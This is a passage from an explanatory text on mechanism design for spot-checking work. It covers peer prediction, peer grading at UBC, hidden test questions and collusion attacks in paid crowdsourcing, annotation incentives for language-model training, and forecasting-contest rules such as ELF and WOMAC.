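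An organiser can estimate sensitivity without knowing any true answers. She replaces some of one worker's reports with random answers and sees how far the score falls. This test assumes that lazy work looks random, so it is the wrong test if lazy workers would grade by neatness instead.

In the longer version of their paper, Xu and colleagues describe testing the measure on 50 simulated workers and 500 tasks, each with four possible answers. Every worker did 50 tasks, and five workers did each task. They based the workers' accuracy on a labelling job on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. At full effort, workers got between 67% and 87% of the tasks right, depending on the true answer, and at zero effort they answered at random. Each worker's pay depended on how many others they outscored.

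At an effort level of 0.6, which works out at about 55% correct answers, the results were as follows.

| Peer-prediction scheme | How it scores a worker | Equivalent share of checks |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | matches with another worker | above 60% |
| Peer truth serum | matches, with rare answers counting for more | above 60% |
| Correlated agreement | matches beyond what chance would produce | just under 50% |
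| Mutual information (two versions) | how much two workers' answers reveal about each other | just under 50% |

An organiser would need expert verdicts on more than 300 of the 500 tasks (60%) to motivate workers as well as output agreement does. This result is much better for peer prediction than that of the earlier simulations by Zhang and Schoenebeck, in which peer prediction was competitive with checking 20% of the tasks.

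The advantage shrinks when everyone puts in less effort, because a worker's score then depends on comparisons with careless colleagues. Giving each worker more tasks helps correlated agreement and mutual information, which must estimate how two workers' answers are related, but makes no difference to the other two. Determinant-based mutual information has especially strong theoretical guarantees but did badly because its scores were so noisy.

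These figures don't settle the dispute with Gao and colleagues. The simulated workers always report what they see, and lazy workers see independent noise, so they have nothing to coordinate on. Output agreement shares first place in the simulation, although it gives Ana and Ben full marks for judging by neatness. Xu and colleagues also check only whether a worker would gain from working slightly more or less than everyone else, not whether the whole group would prefer to stop working. Their results are a reasonable guide for anonymous online workers who can't easily coordinate. For classmates marking essays, where anyone can see the length and spelling, the 2016 model from Gao and colleagues seems closer to reality.

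Several later designs try to make peer prediction work even when graders could agree by reporting something that takes little effort to notice. Xu and colleagues describe one by Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in which people also report this low-effort signal and are rewarded for agreement that it doesn't explain. If Ana and Ben both had to state whether the essay was neat, matching on neatness would earn them nothing extra. The design assumes that people who put in more effort also know what the less careful ones see. An experiment with human participants, published in 2022, found some evidence for this.

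*Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown, 2019) lets the probability of a check depend on the grades that students report. For example, if every student gives high marks to an answer on a very hard problem set, the teacher may find this suspicious and check that answer more often. The teacher has to choose the probabilities carefully, because students may otherwise change the grades they report to avoid a check. According to Zarkoob and colleagues, the method gives the same incentives as a fixed probability with less checking. *Learnersourcing in the Age of AI* (2023), a survey of courses in which students create and review material, mentions work that uses game theory to choose the checks that make the final marks most accurate.

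### Weekly essays in a class of seventy

The University of British Columbia has used the simple scheme. Wright, Thornton and Leyton-Brown (2015) describe it in *Mechanical TA*, named after the software they built for a fourth-year course called "Computers and Society". The course had about 70 students, who each year from 2011 to 2013 wrote eleven weekly essays of about 300 words, too many for the TAs to mark alone. From 2012, three classmates reviewed each essay, and it received the median of their marks.

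All students began as *supervised* reviewers. TAs marked every essay that a supervised student reviewed, and graded the review as well. A student whose reviews were good enough became *independent*, and from then on her marks counted. An independent student got 100% for each review unless a TA checked it, which corresponds to the constant payment in the simple scheme.

If a student failed a check, the teaching assistant could go back and grade her earlier reviews, and she could lose her independent status. After five weeks with three reviews a week, a failed check could affect her marks on up to fifteen reviews instead of one. This is a practical way around the limit on rewards and fines, because the teacher can take back marks that were only provisional.

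In 2011, the bar for independence was low, so many students passed it quickly, but many of them later had to return to supervision after checks and appeals. The teachers raised the bar in 2012. In 2013, they kept the 2012 bar but wrote a more detailed marking guide and added practice essays, which showed students the correct marks as soon as they had entered their own. Every student became independent by the end of the 2013 course, and all but one stayed independent.

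Wright and colleagues also compared the quality of the reviews in 2013. Independent students wrote better reviews than supervised ones, and the 95% intervals for the two groups' averages didn't overlap. This supports the decision to trust the independent students, but it is weak evidence on whether the checks made anyone work harder. Students became independent because they were good reviewers, so their reviews would probably have been better even if the checks had no effect. Exam results were also clearly higher in 2013 than in the two earlier years. But all three years had checks, so the improvement more likely came from the practice essays, the new guide or a stronger class.

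Every essay had some chance of a random check, but TAs checked all essays with marks of 80% or more, so that students couldn't avoid work by giving everyone top marks. In 2013, an acceptable essay was worth 16 out of 20, which is exactly 80%. A lazy reviewer could therefore have made her reviews less likely to be checked by giving every essay 15, although her influence was limited because each essay's mark was the median of three.

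The extra checks also made the results harder to interpret. The records didn't include whether a TA had graded a review because of a random check or an appeal. Students probably appealed bad reviews more often, so the graded reviews were not a representative sample. Wright and colleagues could argue that this made independent students look worse than they were, which strengthens their comparison. If they had recorded the reason for each check, they could also have used the random checks alone to estimate the quality of the unchecked reviews.

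The software's successor, Mechanical TA 2, by default picks essays at random for TAs to check, and TAs can add others that look suspicious. It also uses the pattern of each student's marks to estimate how often she reads the essays and how accurate she is when she does. Zarkoob and Leyton-Brown designed it to give low scores to students who always mark close to the class average or who mark erratically, and teachers can count these scores toward the course grade. Giving the average mark is therefore no longer safe for a student who hasn't read the essay. Marking by neatness might still be safe, because those marks vary from essay to essay and agree with the marks of other students who do the same. To detect these students, the software would have to compare their marks with the TAs' marks or with known grades on practice essays.

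## Hidden test questions in paid online labelling

Organisations that need labels for thousands of photos or sentences often buy them on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Some workers click at random. To catch them, the organisations mix in *hidden test questions*, also called gold questions, whose answers they already know. The workers are the predictors here, and the judge is whoever wrote the answer key. Unlike Samantha or the teaching assistants, this judge decides the correct answers before the work begins.

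*Swift Linked Data Miner* (2017), a paper on software that extracts general rules from online databases, describes two common uses of test questions. In the first, a newcomer must pass a quiz of test questions before she can earn anything. In the second, each page of work contains one test question, and a worker who gets it wrong loses her pay for that page. The paper cites a recommendation that 10 to 20% of questions be test questions. Some should have the answer "yes" and some "no", so nobody can pass by always giving the same answer.

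Figure Eight, a platform formerly called CrowdFlower, used test questions both to screen workers and to check their later work. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) describes the platform's default settings. Workers first took a quiz of ten test questions, then got pages that each had nine ordinary items and one test question. They had to get at least 70% of the test questions right.

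A pass mark is a crude incentive. If the pass mark is seven out of ten yes-or-no questions, someone who guesses will pass about one time in six. Ipeirotis (2011) pointed out in a talk that good workers have no reason to do better than the pass mark, while the organiser loses decent workers who fall just short of it. He proposed paying each worker according to the measured quality of their work.

### Why organisers reuse the answers

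An expert's answer to one test question can be used to test many workers. Checco and colleagues consider a job with 2,000 ordinary items and 100 test questions, in which three workers label each ordinary item, giving 6,000 ordinary answers. If every worker takes the quiz and completes one page, the job needs about 667 workers, and each test question gets about 73 answers. If every worker completes nine pages, the job needs only 74 workers, but each test question still gets about 14 answers. An expert who instead checked an ordinary item after the work would test only the three workers who had labelled it.

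*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports a rule of thumb that the number of test questions each worker needs is the square root of the number of labels she provides. By this rule, a worker who labels 100 items needs 10 test questions, and one who labels 900 needs 30.

### Double or nothing

A worker who isn't sure of an answer will usually guess, because most jobs pay her by the number of items she completes. In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) propose a payment rule that gives her a reason to skip the item instead. The organiser chooses a threshold T and wants workers to answer only when they are more than T confident. After the work, the organiser looks at the G test questions and pays

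bonus = B × s₁ × s₂ × … × s_G

where B is a base amount. Each s is 1/T if the worker answered that test question correctly, 1 if she skipped it and 0 if she got it wrong. A single wrong answer therefore wipes out the whole bonus. A worker who gets everything right earns B / T^G, so an organiser who can afford a bonus of at most M sets B to M × T^G. Any fixed fee comes on top.

With T = 1/2, three test questions and a maximum of 80 cents, the bonus starts at 10 cents and doubles with each correct answer.

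| Result on the three test questions | Bonus |
|---|---|
| All skipped | 10 cents |
| One right, two skipped | 20 cents |
| Two right, one skipped | 40 cents |
| All right | 80 cents |
| Any wrong | 0 |

To see why the threshold works, suppose the worker's best answer to a test question has probability p of being right. Let R be the bonus she would get from the other test questions if she skipped this one. If she answers, she gets R/T with probability p and nothing otherwise, which is pR/T on average. This is more than R exactly when p is above T. Not knowing which items are test questions doesn't change her best choice, just as the random draw didn't for Samantha's predictors.

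Suppose she is 90% sure of one test question, 60% sure of the second and 30% sure of the third. If she answers the first two and skips the third, she expects 10 × 1.8 × 1.2 = 21.6 cents. Answering all three would cut this to about 13 cents, and answering only the first would cut it to 18.

Other rules also make skipping worthwhile at the right threshold. For example, the organiser could add up separate rewards of 26.7 cents for each correct answer, 13.3 cents for each skipped question and nothing for a wrong answer. Shah and Zhou single out their own rule with a condition they call "no free lunch": a worker who attempts at least one test question and gets every attempted one wrong earns only the minimum. On its own, this condition is much milder than cancelling the bonus after one mistake, but they prove that only their rule meets it and also makes workers answer exactly when their confidence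 is above T.

The proof starts from a worker whose confidence is exactly T. She must be indifferent between answering and skipping, whatever her results on the other questions, so

T × pay(right) + (1 − T) × pay(wrong) = pay(skipped)

Now suppose she has one wrong answer and has skipped the rest. By the no-free-lunch condition, her bonus is zero. By the equation, her average bonus would also have been zero if she had answered one of the skipped questions. Bonuses can't be negative, so she must get nothing whether that answer is right or wrong. Repeating this step for each skipped question shows that one wrong answer always makes the bonus zero. The equation then reduces to pay(right) = pay(skipped) / T, which is the multiplicative rule.

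The multiplicative rule also pays less to idle predictors, like the one who earned $3,200 for Samantha's papers without reading them. If every question has two options, a worker who guesses at random expects 10 cents, the same as one who skips everything. Both would expect 40 cents under the additive rule. A worker who is 90% sure of every answer expects 58 cents under the multiplicative rule and 72 under the additive one. Careful work earns her an extra 48 cents under the multiplicative rule but only 32 under the additive rule, even though the additive rule costs the organiser more. Shah and Zhou prove that the organiser can't reduce the 10 cents for skipping everything to zero, because a worker who knew nothing would then prefer to guess.

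The drawback is that a careful worker can lose her bonus through bad luck. With three test questions, the worker who is 90% sure of everything loses it 27% of the time, and with eight she loses it 57% of the time. Shah and Zhou argue that people do tens to hundreds of small tasks a day, so their luck averages out. This argument is weaker for someone who does one long job. A mistake in the answer key would also take the bonus from every careful worker who got that question.

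### The trials on Mechanical Turk

Between June and October 2013, Shah and Zhou tried the rule on nine tasks, which ranged from spotting the Golden Gate Bridge in photographs to transcribing audio clips. They compared three payment schemes, with 35 workers per scheme on each task, for a total of 945 sets of answers. The first scheme paid a fixed sum for each correct test answer and did not let workers skip questions. The second let them skip and used the multiplicative rule. The third also asked workers how sure they were and paid them by an extended version of the rule.

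The bonus depended on two to eight test questions. In the bridge task, for example, the first scheme paid 5 cents for each of three test questions. The second started the bonus at 5.9 cents and increased it by half with each correct answer, up to about 20 cents.

Workers made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted when they could skip some. This is partly because skipping the hardest questions automatically lowers the error rate on the rest. For a fairer comparison, Shah and Zhou combined answers on the five multiple-choice tasks by majority vote among three to eleven workers. In most cases, the scheme that allowed skipping produced fewer wrong labels than the one that didn't, and in many cases it at least halved the error rate. The total cost was about the same or lower.

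The trials introduced the skip option and the new payment rule together, so they don't show which of the two produced the effect. Perhaps a skip button with ordinary pay would have done nearly as well. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary. They didn't expect workers to fully understand the payment rule in a task that took a few minutes and paid a few cents, and they doubted that moderate changes in the amounts would have changed the results much.

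### Finding the test questions by counting

The multiplicative rule gives workers a strong reason to find out which items are test questions, since a single mistake on one of them loses them the whole bonus. Reusing the test questions makes them easy to find. In the job with 2,000 ordinary items, suppose 50 workers have each taken the quiz and completed one page. Together they have seen each test question 5.5 times on average, but have seen only about a fifth of the ordinary items. Workers who compare notes can therefore pick out the test questions by counting how often each item appears.

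Checco, Bates and Demartini first described this attack in *All That Glitters Is Gold* (2018). In the design they published in 2020, each worker installs a browser extension that removes identifying details from the page and turns every item into a short numerical fingerprint. Similar items get similar fingerprints, so small changes don't disguise a repeated question. A shared server counts the fingerprints and tries to sort them into a rare group and a frequent group. Once the groups are distinct enough, the extension shows each worker how likely an item is to be a test question. The workers don't share answers, and nobody can recover the original text from the fingerprints.

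Checco and colleagues simulated the attack on the records of two real jobs, in which workers had classified political sentences by policy area and left-right position. In the first job, the test questions looked like the other items, so counting was the only way to find them. The simulated workers spent time only on the items that the extension flagged.

| | First job | Second job |
|---|---|---|
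| Workers | 336 | 230 |
| Answers | 29,594 | 76,183 |
| Different questions | 2,700 | 13,371 |
| Share of test questions | 12.4%, or 4.4% in some simulations | 4.3% |
| Answers per ordinary item | 10, or 4 in some simulations | 5 |
| Time needed once detection worked | about a fifth, if either figure above was low | about half |

In both jobs, the workers' average accuracy on test questions stayed above the 70% pass mark, so the organiser would have seen nothing wrong even if workers were ignoring eight of the ten items on every page.

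The simulations assume that every worker uses the extension. Checco and colleagues estimate that if only 10% did, they would save almost no time because they would pool too few sightings. The extension would therefore pose little threat unless it became popular. Many workers already use browser extensions and forums to find well-paid tasks.

A separate experiment tested what people do when they know where the test questions are. The 244 participants, from 46 countries, read customer reviews of shoes and clothes and decided whether each mentioned a size or fit problem. One group saw every test question flagged, and a control group saw no flags. The first group spent more time on the flagged questions but the same time overall, and its accuracy rose from 79% to 87%. After the first three pages, while workers were still finding out whether to trust the flags, accuracy on ordinary items was 92%,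 compared with 64% in the control group. Over the whole task, the improvement on ordinary items was not statistically significant. A third group, whose flags missed some test questions and marked others with low confidence, did no better than the control group.

Checco and colleagues suggest that workers were less stressed when they knew which questions counted. But the organisers had given these workers the tool and could see everything they did. People who installed it secretly to save time might behave more like the simulated workers.

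### Defences

Checco and colleagues considered several defences, and most are either weak or expensive.

| Defence | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Use more test questions | Going from 4.4% to 12.4% adds about 54% to the cost of the job |
| Get more answers for each ordinary item | It costs more and helps only a little |
| Show the least-seen test question first | It made no significant difference in a simulation |
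| Look for workers who disagree on ordinary items | Colluding workers can all choose the first option |
| Look for workers who answer too fast | It also catches honest fast workers, and cheats can do several jobs at once |
| Replace the text with images | The platform would need major changes |

The fourth defence is a form of peer prediction, and it fails for the same reason it did with Ana and Ben. Keeping the same workers for longer is more promising, because fewer people then take the quiz and each test question appears less often. In the earlier example, having each worker do nine pages instead of one reduced the number of answers per test question from 73 to 14. Test questions still appear far more often than ordinary items, which get three answers each.

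Checco et al. conclude in *Quality Control Attack Schemes in Crowdsourcing* that the most common defences don't work in practice. This is fair if most workers collude, but probably too pessimistic if few do.

A better defence would be to give every worker a fresh test question, which is affordable only if a computer can write the questions. Oleson, Sorokin and colleagues (2011) had already shown in *Programmatic Gold* how to generate test questions semi-automatically from a small handwritten set. This makes the questions cheaper, but the variants must differ enough that their fingerprints don't match. *Swift Linked Data Miner* used a logic program to find statements that followed from what the database already contained, so the correct answer had to be "yes". Abraham, Alonso and colleagues (2013) proposed an adaptive automated method in *Crowdsourcing Gold-HIT Creation at Scale*, but tested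 it only in a simplified model.

Some organisers tell workers which questions are tests and use them to give feedback. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* tested this approach on tasks such as marking objects in images, where a worker can put in more or less effort. Testing workers both before and during the work maintained quality better than doing either alone, and warnings and bonuses helped further. Visible tests can teach workers what a good answer looks like, but a worker's results on them are poor evidence of how carefully that worker does the rest of the work.

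### Labels for training language models

Companies that train language models pay people to read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Hidden test questions are hard to use for this task because careful people often disagree. If 60% of careful annotators prefer answer A, then 40% of them will fail a test question that counts A as correct, while half of the annotators who choose at random will pass it.

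In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) require that a hidden test question have a nearly certain correct answer and look like the other questions. They find such questions with a reward model, a program trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer, by selecting the pairs of answers on which it is most confident. For the top tenth of pairs by confidence, the program agreed with the human labels more than 90% of the time in most of the six datasets they tried.

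In an experiment with 90 annotators, they then compared these disguised test questions with obvious attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. For both types, annotators who answered every test question correctly were more accurate on ordinary items than those who missed at least one. The gap was larger for the disguised questions, so those identified careful annotators better. The comparison doesn't show that either type made anyone more careful.

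The two requirements also conflict. The selected pairs have the same format as the others, but they are the easiest ones in the dataset. An annotator could skim every pair, choose the better answer when it was obvious and guess at random when it wasn't. She would pass nearly every test without knowing which items were tests, and her labels on the difficult pairs would be useless.

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare paying annotators a bonus for passing a test with pay that rises steadily with measured quality. Both leave the company short of the result it could get by observing quality directly. With n checked items, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the bonus and 1/n for the steadily rising pay. Going from 100 to 400 checked items therefore reduces the shortfall by slightly more than half with the bonus, but by three quarters with the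 rising pay. More checking helps less with a bonus because annotators can aim closer to the pass mark when the test is more precise. This supports Ipeirotis's objection to pass marks, at least when the organiser checks many items.

The same paper proposes checking whether annotators are consistent with themselves, which requires no answer key. But someone who always prefers the longer answer is also consistent, so this check can reward work done without careful reading.

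### Choosing the checks after the work

A test encourages care on every item only if people can't tell it from the other items while they work, whether by its wording, its difficulty or how often it appears. The random draw for Samantha's papers meets this condition if it takes place after the predictors submit their forecasts. Hidden test questions exist before the work starts, so workers may recognise them. Contests face the same problem when entrants discover which items will be scored, as happened in Deep Funding.

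An organiser worried about pooling can ask experts to label a random sample of items after the workers have finished. Liu, Cai and colleagues mention this as an alternative to planting test questions in advance. But the organiser can then no longer use each expert answer to test dozens of workers. In the job with 2,000 ordinary items and nine pages per worker, 100 hidden test questions were enough to test each of the 74 workers 19 times. Experts would have to label about 470 items to test the workers as often with a random sample drawn afterwards.

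## Forecasting contests that reward only the best

Most organisers who want many forecasts hold a contest, score the entries, and give a prize or a title to the best, instead of paying for each forecast. Kaggle runs machine-learning competitions this way, and Netflix offered a million dollars for the program that best predicted how its users would rate films. The Good Judgment Project, a geopolitical forecasting tournament, named its top 2% "superforecasters". Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, point out that one big prize attracts more attention than many small payments and is simpler to pay. Paying by rank can also be far cheaper, as the first section explained.

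A contestant who wants the prize has to maximise her chance of finishing first, which is not the same as maximising her expected score.

### Why bolder forecasts win more often

Suppose Samantha will review one paper, and Ruth believes it has a 70% chance of getting a high score. Ruth has one rival, whose forecast is equally likely to fall anywhere between 60% and 80% and is independent of the outcome. Under the quadratic score, the higher forecast wins if the paper gets a high score, and the lower one wins if it doesn't.

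| Ruth reports | Her expected score | Her chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.79 | 50% |
| 75% | 0.7875 | 60% |
| 80% | 0.78 | 70% |

At 80%, Ruth's forecast is above her rival's in every case, so she wins whenever the paper gets a high score. Reporting 80% lowers her expected score by 0.01 but raises her chance of winning by 20 percentage points.

Checking more answers doesn't remove the problem. Suppose twenty predictors all believe 70% for each of the hundred papers, and Samantha reviews ten. If everyone is honest, they all tie, and each has a 5% chance of the prize. If Ruth instead reports 71% on every paper, she beats the other nineteen whenever at least eight of the ten reviewed papers get high scores, which happens 38% of the time. This lowers her expected score by 0.0001 per paper. But the others can make the same calculation, and if they all moved to 71%, Ruth would do best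 to go back to 70% and win 62% of the time. Her best report therefore depends on what her rivals report as well as on the papers.

*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) gives the standard analysis. Two forecasters predict one event, and each cares partly about her own score and partly about beating the other. A competitive forecaster should typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%. The paper shows her best report against an honest rival and what happens when both compete. It also explains how to correct the reports afterwards, though in practice the decision maker would have to guess how much each forecaster wanted to win.

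Contests about quantities have the same problem. Sempere's *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* describes a contest with a single prize that asked how much Biden would win or lose Georgia by. A close race was the most likely result, but a bolder guess might have had a better chance of winning the prize because most entries bunched in the middle. Even a small move away from the other guesses can improve the odds. If three people must guess a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and all say 0.5, each wins a third of the time. If one of them guesses 0.49 instead, that person wins nearly half the time.

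Some entrants do choose their forecasts strategically. In 2017, Andrew Landgraf won Kaggle's annual contest on the US college basketball tournament. In an interview that Witkowski and colleagues quote, he said he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries. He then looked for the submission with "the highest chance of finishing with a prize", which meant a place in the top five. This hurts the organiser, because the winning forecasts weren't simply Landgraf's best estimates and he spent part of his effort predicting his rivals' entries. One winner's account doesn't show how common this strategy is.

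### How many checks it takes to find the best predictor

A contest with few checks often picks the wrong person even if everyone is honest. Suppose the better of two predictors scores 0.02 more per item on average, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.15. Over m checks, her lead averages 0.02m, while luck typically moves it by 0.15√m. She therefore wins with probability

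Φ(0.02√m / 0.15)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a bell-curve variable lands below z standard deviations above its mean. This gives 66% for 10 checks, 77% for 30, 91% for 100 and 99% for 300. If her lead were half as large, she would need four times as many checks for the same chance.

The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that one of them wins by luck. If every rival is 0.02 behind, about 150 checks give the best predictor a 95% chance of beating a single rival. For the same chance of beating every rival, about 370 checks are enough against ten, 610 against a hundred and 850 against a thousand. The number of checks grows slowly because very lucky runs are rare, but even 150 is far more than Samantha's ten papers.

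In real contests, the contestants vary in ability, which can produce stranger results. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a contest with 300 honest contestants and 100 questions, whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. Each contestant's forecasts were off by a fixed amount, randomly too high or too low on each question. The size of this error was spread evenly across contestants, from almost zero for the best to 30 percentage points for the worst.

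In a two-person contest, a perfect forecaster beat someone with 10-point errors 87% of the time. In the full tournament, the very best never won, and the winner most often ranked around hundredth in accuracy.

The most accurate contestants give nearly the same forecasts and get nearly the same score, so together they have about as much chance of winning as one person. The less accurate ones do worse on average, but their scores vary more, and the luckiest of them wins. Aldous illustrates this with 100 questions that all have even odds. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time and gets a total penalty of exactly 25. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random gets a penalty of 26 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1, and beats the perfect forecaster roughly 15% of the time. Against twenty such rivals, the perfect forecaster would finish first about one time in twenty.

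Aldous assumes in his simulation that contestants' errors are independent, but he concedes that real forecasters rely on much the same evidence and probably tend to err in the same direction. The paradox also faded when he made even the best contestants less accurate, although the most accurate contestants still won less often than one might expect. He cites research in which superforecasters stayed accurate over hundreds of later questions, so the Good Judgment Project evidently found some real skill.

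The paradox matters less if the organiser needs a good forecaster rather than the best one. The hundredth contestant's 10-point errors worsen the quadratic score by only 0.1² = 0.01 per question, so the typical winner was still nearly as useful as a perfect forecaster.

### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that if a contest has one prize and chooses the winner without randomness, honesty can't always be strictly better than every alternative. For each set of outcomes, a contestant either wins or loses. Only finitely many patterns of winning and losing are possible, but she could report infinitely many probabilities, so some reports must do equally well.

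Their solution is a lottery in which better forecasts have better odds. Simply making the odds proportional to scores would encourage dishonest reports. Suppose two forecasters both believe an event is 90% likely. If both report 90%, each has a 50% chance of the prize, but if one reports 80% instead, her chance rises to 50.9%. An extra point raises a forecaster's chance of winning more when everyone has scored badly, so she gains by shifting her report towards the less likely outcome.

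The Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, or ELF, subtracts instead of dividing. It borrows the idea from Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, who compare each forecaster's payment with the average payment to the others. With n forecasters, forecaster i wins with probability

fᵢ = 1/n + (1/n) × (Sᵢ − average score of the others)

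where Sᵢ is her quadratic score or another proper score between 0 and 1. Suppose three people give a paper a 90%, 70% and 40% chance of a high score, and it gets one.

| Forecast | Score | Average of the other two | Chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.775 | 40.5% |
| 70% | 0.91 | 0.815 | 36.5% |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.95 | 23.0% |

The chances always add up to 100%, because whatever one forecaster gains, the others lose. None can be negative, because scores stay between 0 and 1. (This rules out the logarithmic score, which has no floor.)

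Honest reporting gives a forecaster her best chance of the prize, whatever her rivals do. Her report affects only her own score, which the formula multiplies by the constant 1/n, so she maximises her chance of winning by maximising her expected score. Under a proper rule, she does that by reporting what she believes. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter, as with the lottery tickets in the first section.

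With several papers, the organiser can average each forecaster's chances over all of them and hold a single draw. This is the same as picking one paper at random and running the lottery on that paper alone. Samantha would therefore need to review only one paper to keep the forecasters honest.

However, this lottery barely rewards skill, because no predictor's chance of winning can exceed 2/n. With twenty predictors, reading the hundred papers carefully raises a predictor's average score by 0.05 and her chance of winning by 0.05/20, or a quarter of a percentage point. If the reading costs her $200, the prize would have to be at least $80,000 to make it worthwhile. Paying all twenty by the plain quadratic rule would cost $68,000.

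A second version, I-ELF, runs a separate lottery for each checked item and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Forecasters have an incentive to report honestly if they believe that the items are independent, because a better chance in one lottery then always means a better chance of winning the prize. This condition could easily fail for Samantha's papers, because if she turns out to be harsher than expected on one, she may well be harsher on all of them.

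I-ELF almost always picks the most accurate forecaster when there are enough independent items, but it needs a great many of them. A predictor who scores 0.02 higher per item on average than her only rival wins each lottery 51% of the time. After 100 checks, she has a 58% chance of the prize, compared with 91% under the highest-score rule.

Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, get by with fewer checks by accepting reports that are only approximately honest. Their method comes from online learning, in which a program gradually gives more weight to the advisers who have been most accurate. In one such rule, Soft Max, a forecaster's chance of winning is proportional to

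exp(η × total score)

where η is a small number set by the organiser. When η is small, no single item changes the odds much, so the chance of winning rises almost in a straight line with the score on that item. A nearly honest report is then best. For example, if η is 0.1 and a large field says 50%, someone who believes 70% does best to report about 71%.

Frongillo and colleagues show that the number of checks needed to find someone within ε of the best of n forecasters grows in proportion to log(n)/ε². Roughly, this is because a lead of ε per item over m items multiplies a forecaster's odds by exp(ηmε). To outweigh n rivals, this factor must exceed n, so ηmε must exceed log n. If the organiser sets η to about ε to keep the distortion similarly small, m must be about log(n)/ε².

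The table compares the rules for the two predictors who are 0.02 apart.

| How the organiser picks the winner | Are honest reports best? | Checks needed for the better predictor to win 91% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total score | Not in general | 100 |
| Soft Max with η = 0.1 | Nearly | about 1,200 |
| One lottery per item (I-ELF) | Yes, if items are independent | about 4,400 |
| A single lottery (ELF) | Yes | impossible: she wins 51% of the time |

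Both kinds of lottery make contestants honest by adding luck, which takes more verdicts to overcome. This is a drawback when verdicts are the main expense. The problem is worse for I-ELF in larger contests, because the number of checks it needs grows slightly faster than the number of contestants. In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) say they know of no meaningful competition that has used either ELF or the method of Frongillo and colleagues, and they think organisers dislike the randomness.

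### When the highest-score rule is nearly honest

Exaggerating can still help a forecaster win a contest with many questions, though many people assume otherwise. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) show this in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025.

Their counterexample has one contestant who knows much more than the rest. She knows that each of 100 events has a 70% chance of going a particular way, while her rivals know nothing and say 50% for every event. If she honestly reports 70%, she wins if at least 61 events go as expected, which has a 98% chance of happening. If she reports 60%, she needs at least 56, and her chance of winning rises to 99.9%. The lower report reduces her expected score but better protects the lead her knowledge gives her.

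Monroe and colleagues prove that contests that reward only the best forecaster can have no equilibrium in which everyone is even approximately honest, however many events there are. For example, the only forecaster who knows that an event has a 70% chance of happening might report 60% instead. She gains little by doing so, since she would almost certainly win anyway, but the organiser doesn't get the correct probability.

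They also prove that two forecasters will both be approximately honest if each is unsure what the other will report and thinks the contest is reasonably close, with a chance of winning of very roughly 20 to 80%. As with Soft Max, this is because the chance of winning a close contest with many items rises almost in a straight line with the score on any one item. The possible distortion shrinks with the fourth root of the number of events, so sixteen times as many events would halve it.

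But more events also make differences in skill clearer, so the contest may no longer be close. With several strong rivals, a forecaster has to beat the luckiest of them, which again makes exaggeration attractive. Monroe and colleagues therefore expect good forecasters in real contests to exaggerate, as Landgraf's account suggests. They recommend revealing less about the standings during a contest, because people who know they are far ahead or far behind have the most reason to distort their forecasts.

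They conjecture that the highest-score rule can still find one of the best forecasters when the reports are distorted. That would be enough for a company that wants to hire a good forecaster. It would help Samantha's readers less, because they want to use the forecasts themselves for the 90 papers she won't review.

### Scoring against the best forecasters instead of the outcome

Srinivasan and colleagues blame much of the trouble on the noise in outcomes. If an event with a 5% chance happens, someone who said 6% gets a terrible score for an excellent forecast. Their alternative, WOMAC, is short for "wisdom of the most accurate crowd". To score one forecaster on one question, the organiser

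1. sets that forecaster and that question aside,
2. uses the known outcomes to learn whose forecasts deserve the most weight,
3. combines those people's forecasts for the question, and
4. gives the forecaster a penalty equal to her squared distance from the result.

The forecaster with the lowest total penalty wins, and there is no lottery. The authors prefer a version in which step 3 is a simple average of the most accurate forecasters' predictions. Averaging roughly the top 5% worked best in their data.

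The theory behind WOMAC supports it only indirectly. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that if an organiser could score people against the true probabilities, honest reporting would be an equilibrium under some assumptions about beliefs and errors. They also prove that scoring against a less noisy measure makes the best forecaster more likely to win. But they do not prove that WOMAC itself makes people report honestly.

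They tested WOMAC on 1,683 people's answers to 50 questions in a 2023 contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, and on 304 people's answers to 58 questions from a competition funded by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. They scored people on random samples of 5 to 40 questions and measured their accuracy on ten other questions. WOMAC scores predicted this accuracy better than ordinary scores did. However, the contestants had made their forecasts under other rules, so the tests can't show how people would behave if WOMAC decided the prize.

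WOMAC penalises a forecaster for disagreeing with the top group, even when she knows something the group doesn't and turns out to be right. With only ten checks, luck would also play a large part in who belonged to the top group.

With spot-checking, the organiser could also use the method to score everyone on the unchecked papers, because it requires only other people's forecasts. She would first learn from the checked papers whom to trust. This would be a form of peer prediction in which the most accurate predictors take the teaching assistant's role. Contestants would then do best to predict the top group, which is the same as predicting Samantha only if the top group keeps working carefully on papers she never opens.

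### What goes wrong on real platforms

In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) looked at Good Judgment Open, CSET-Foretell and Metaculus, three websites where the public forecasts world events. Some of the problems they found come from prizes and others from the scoring formulas.

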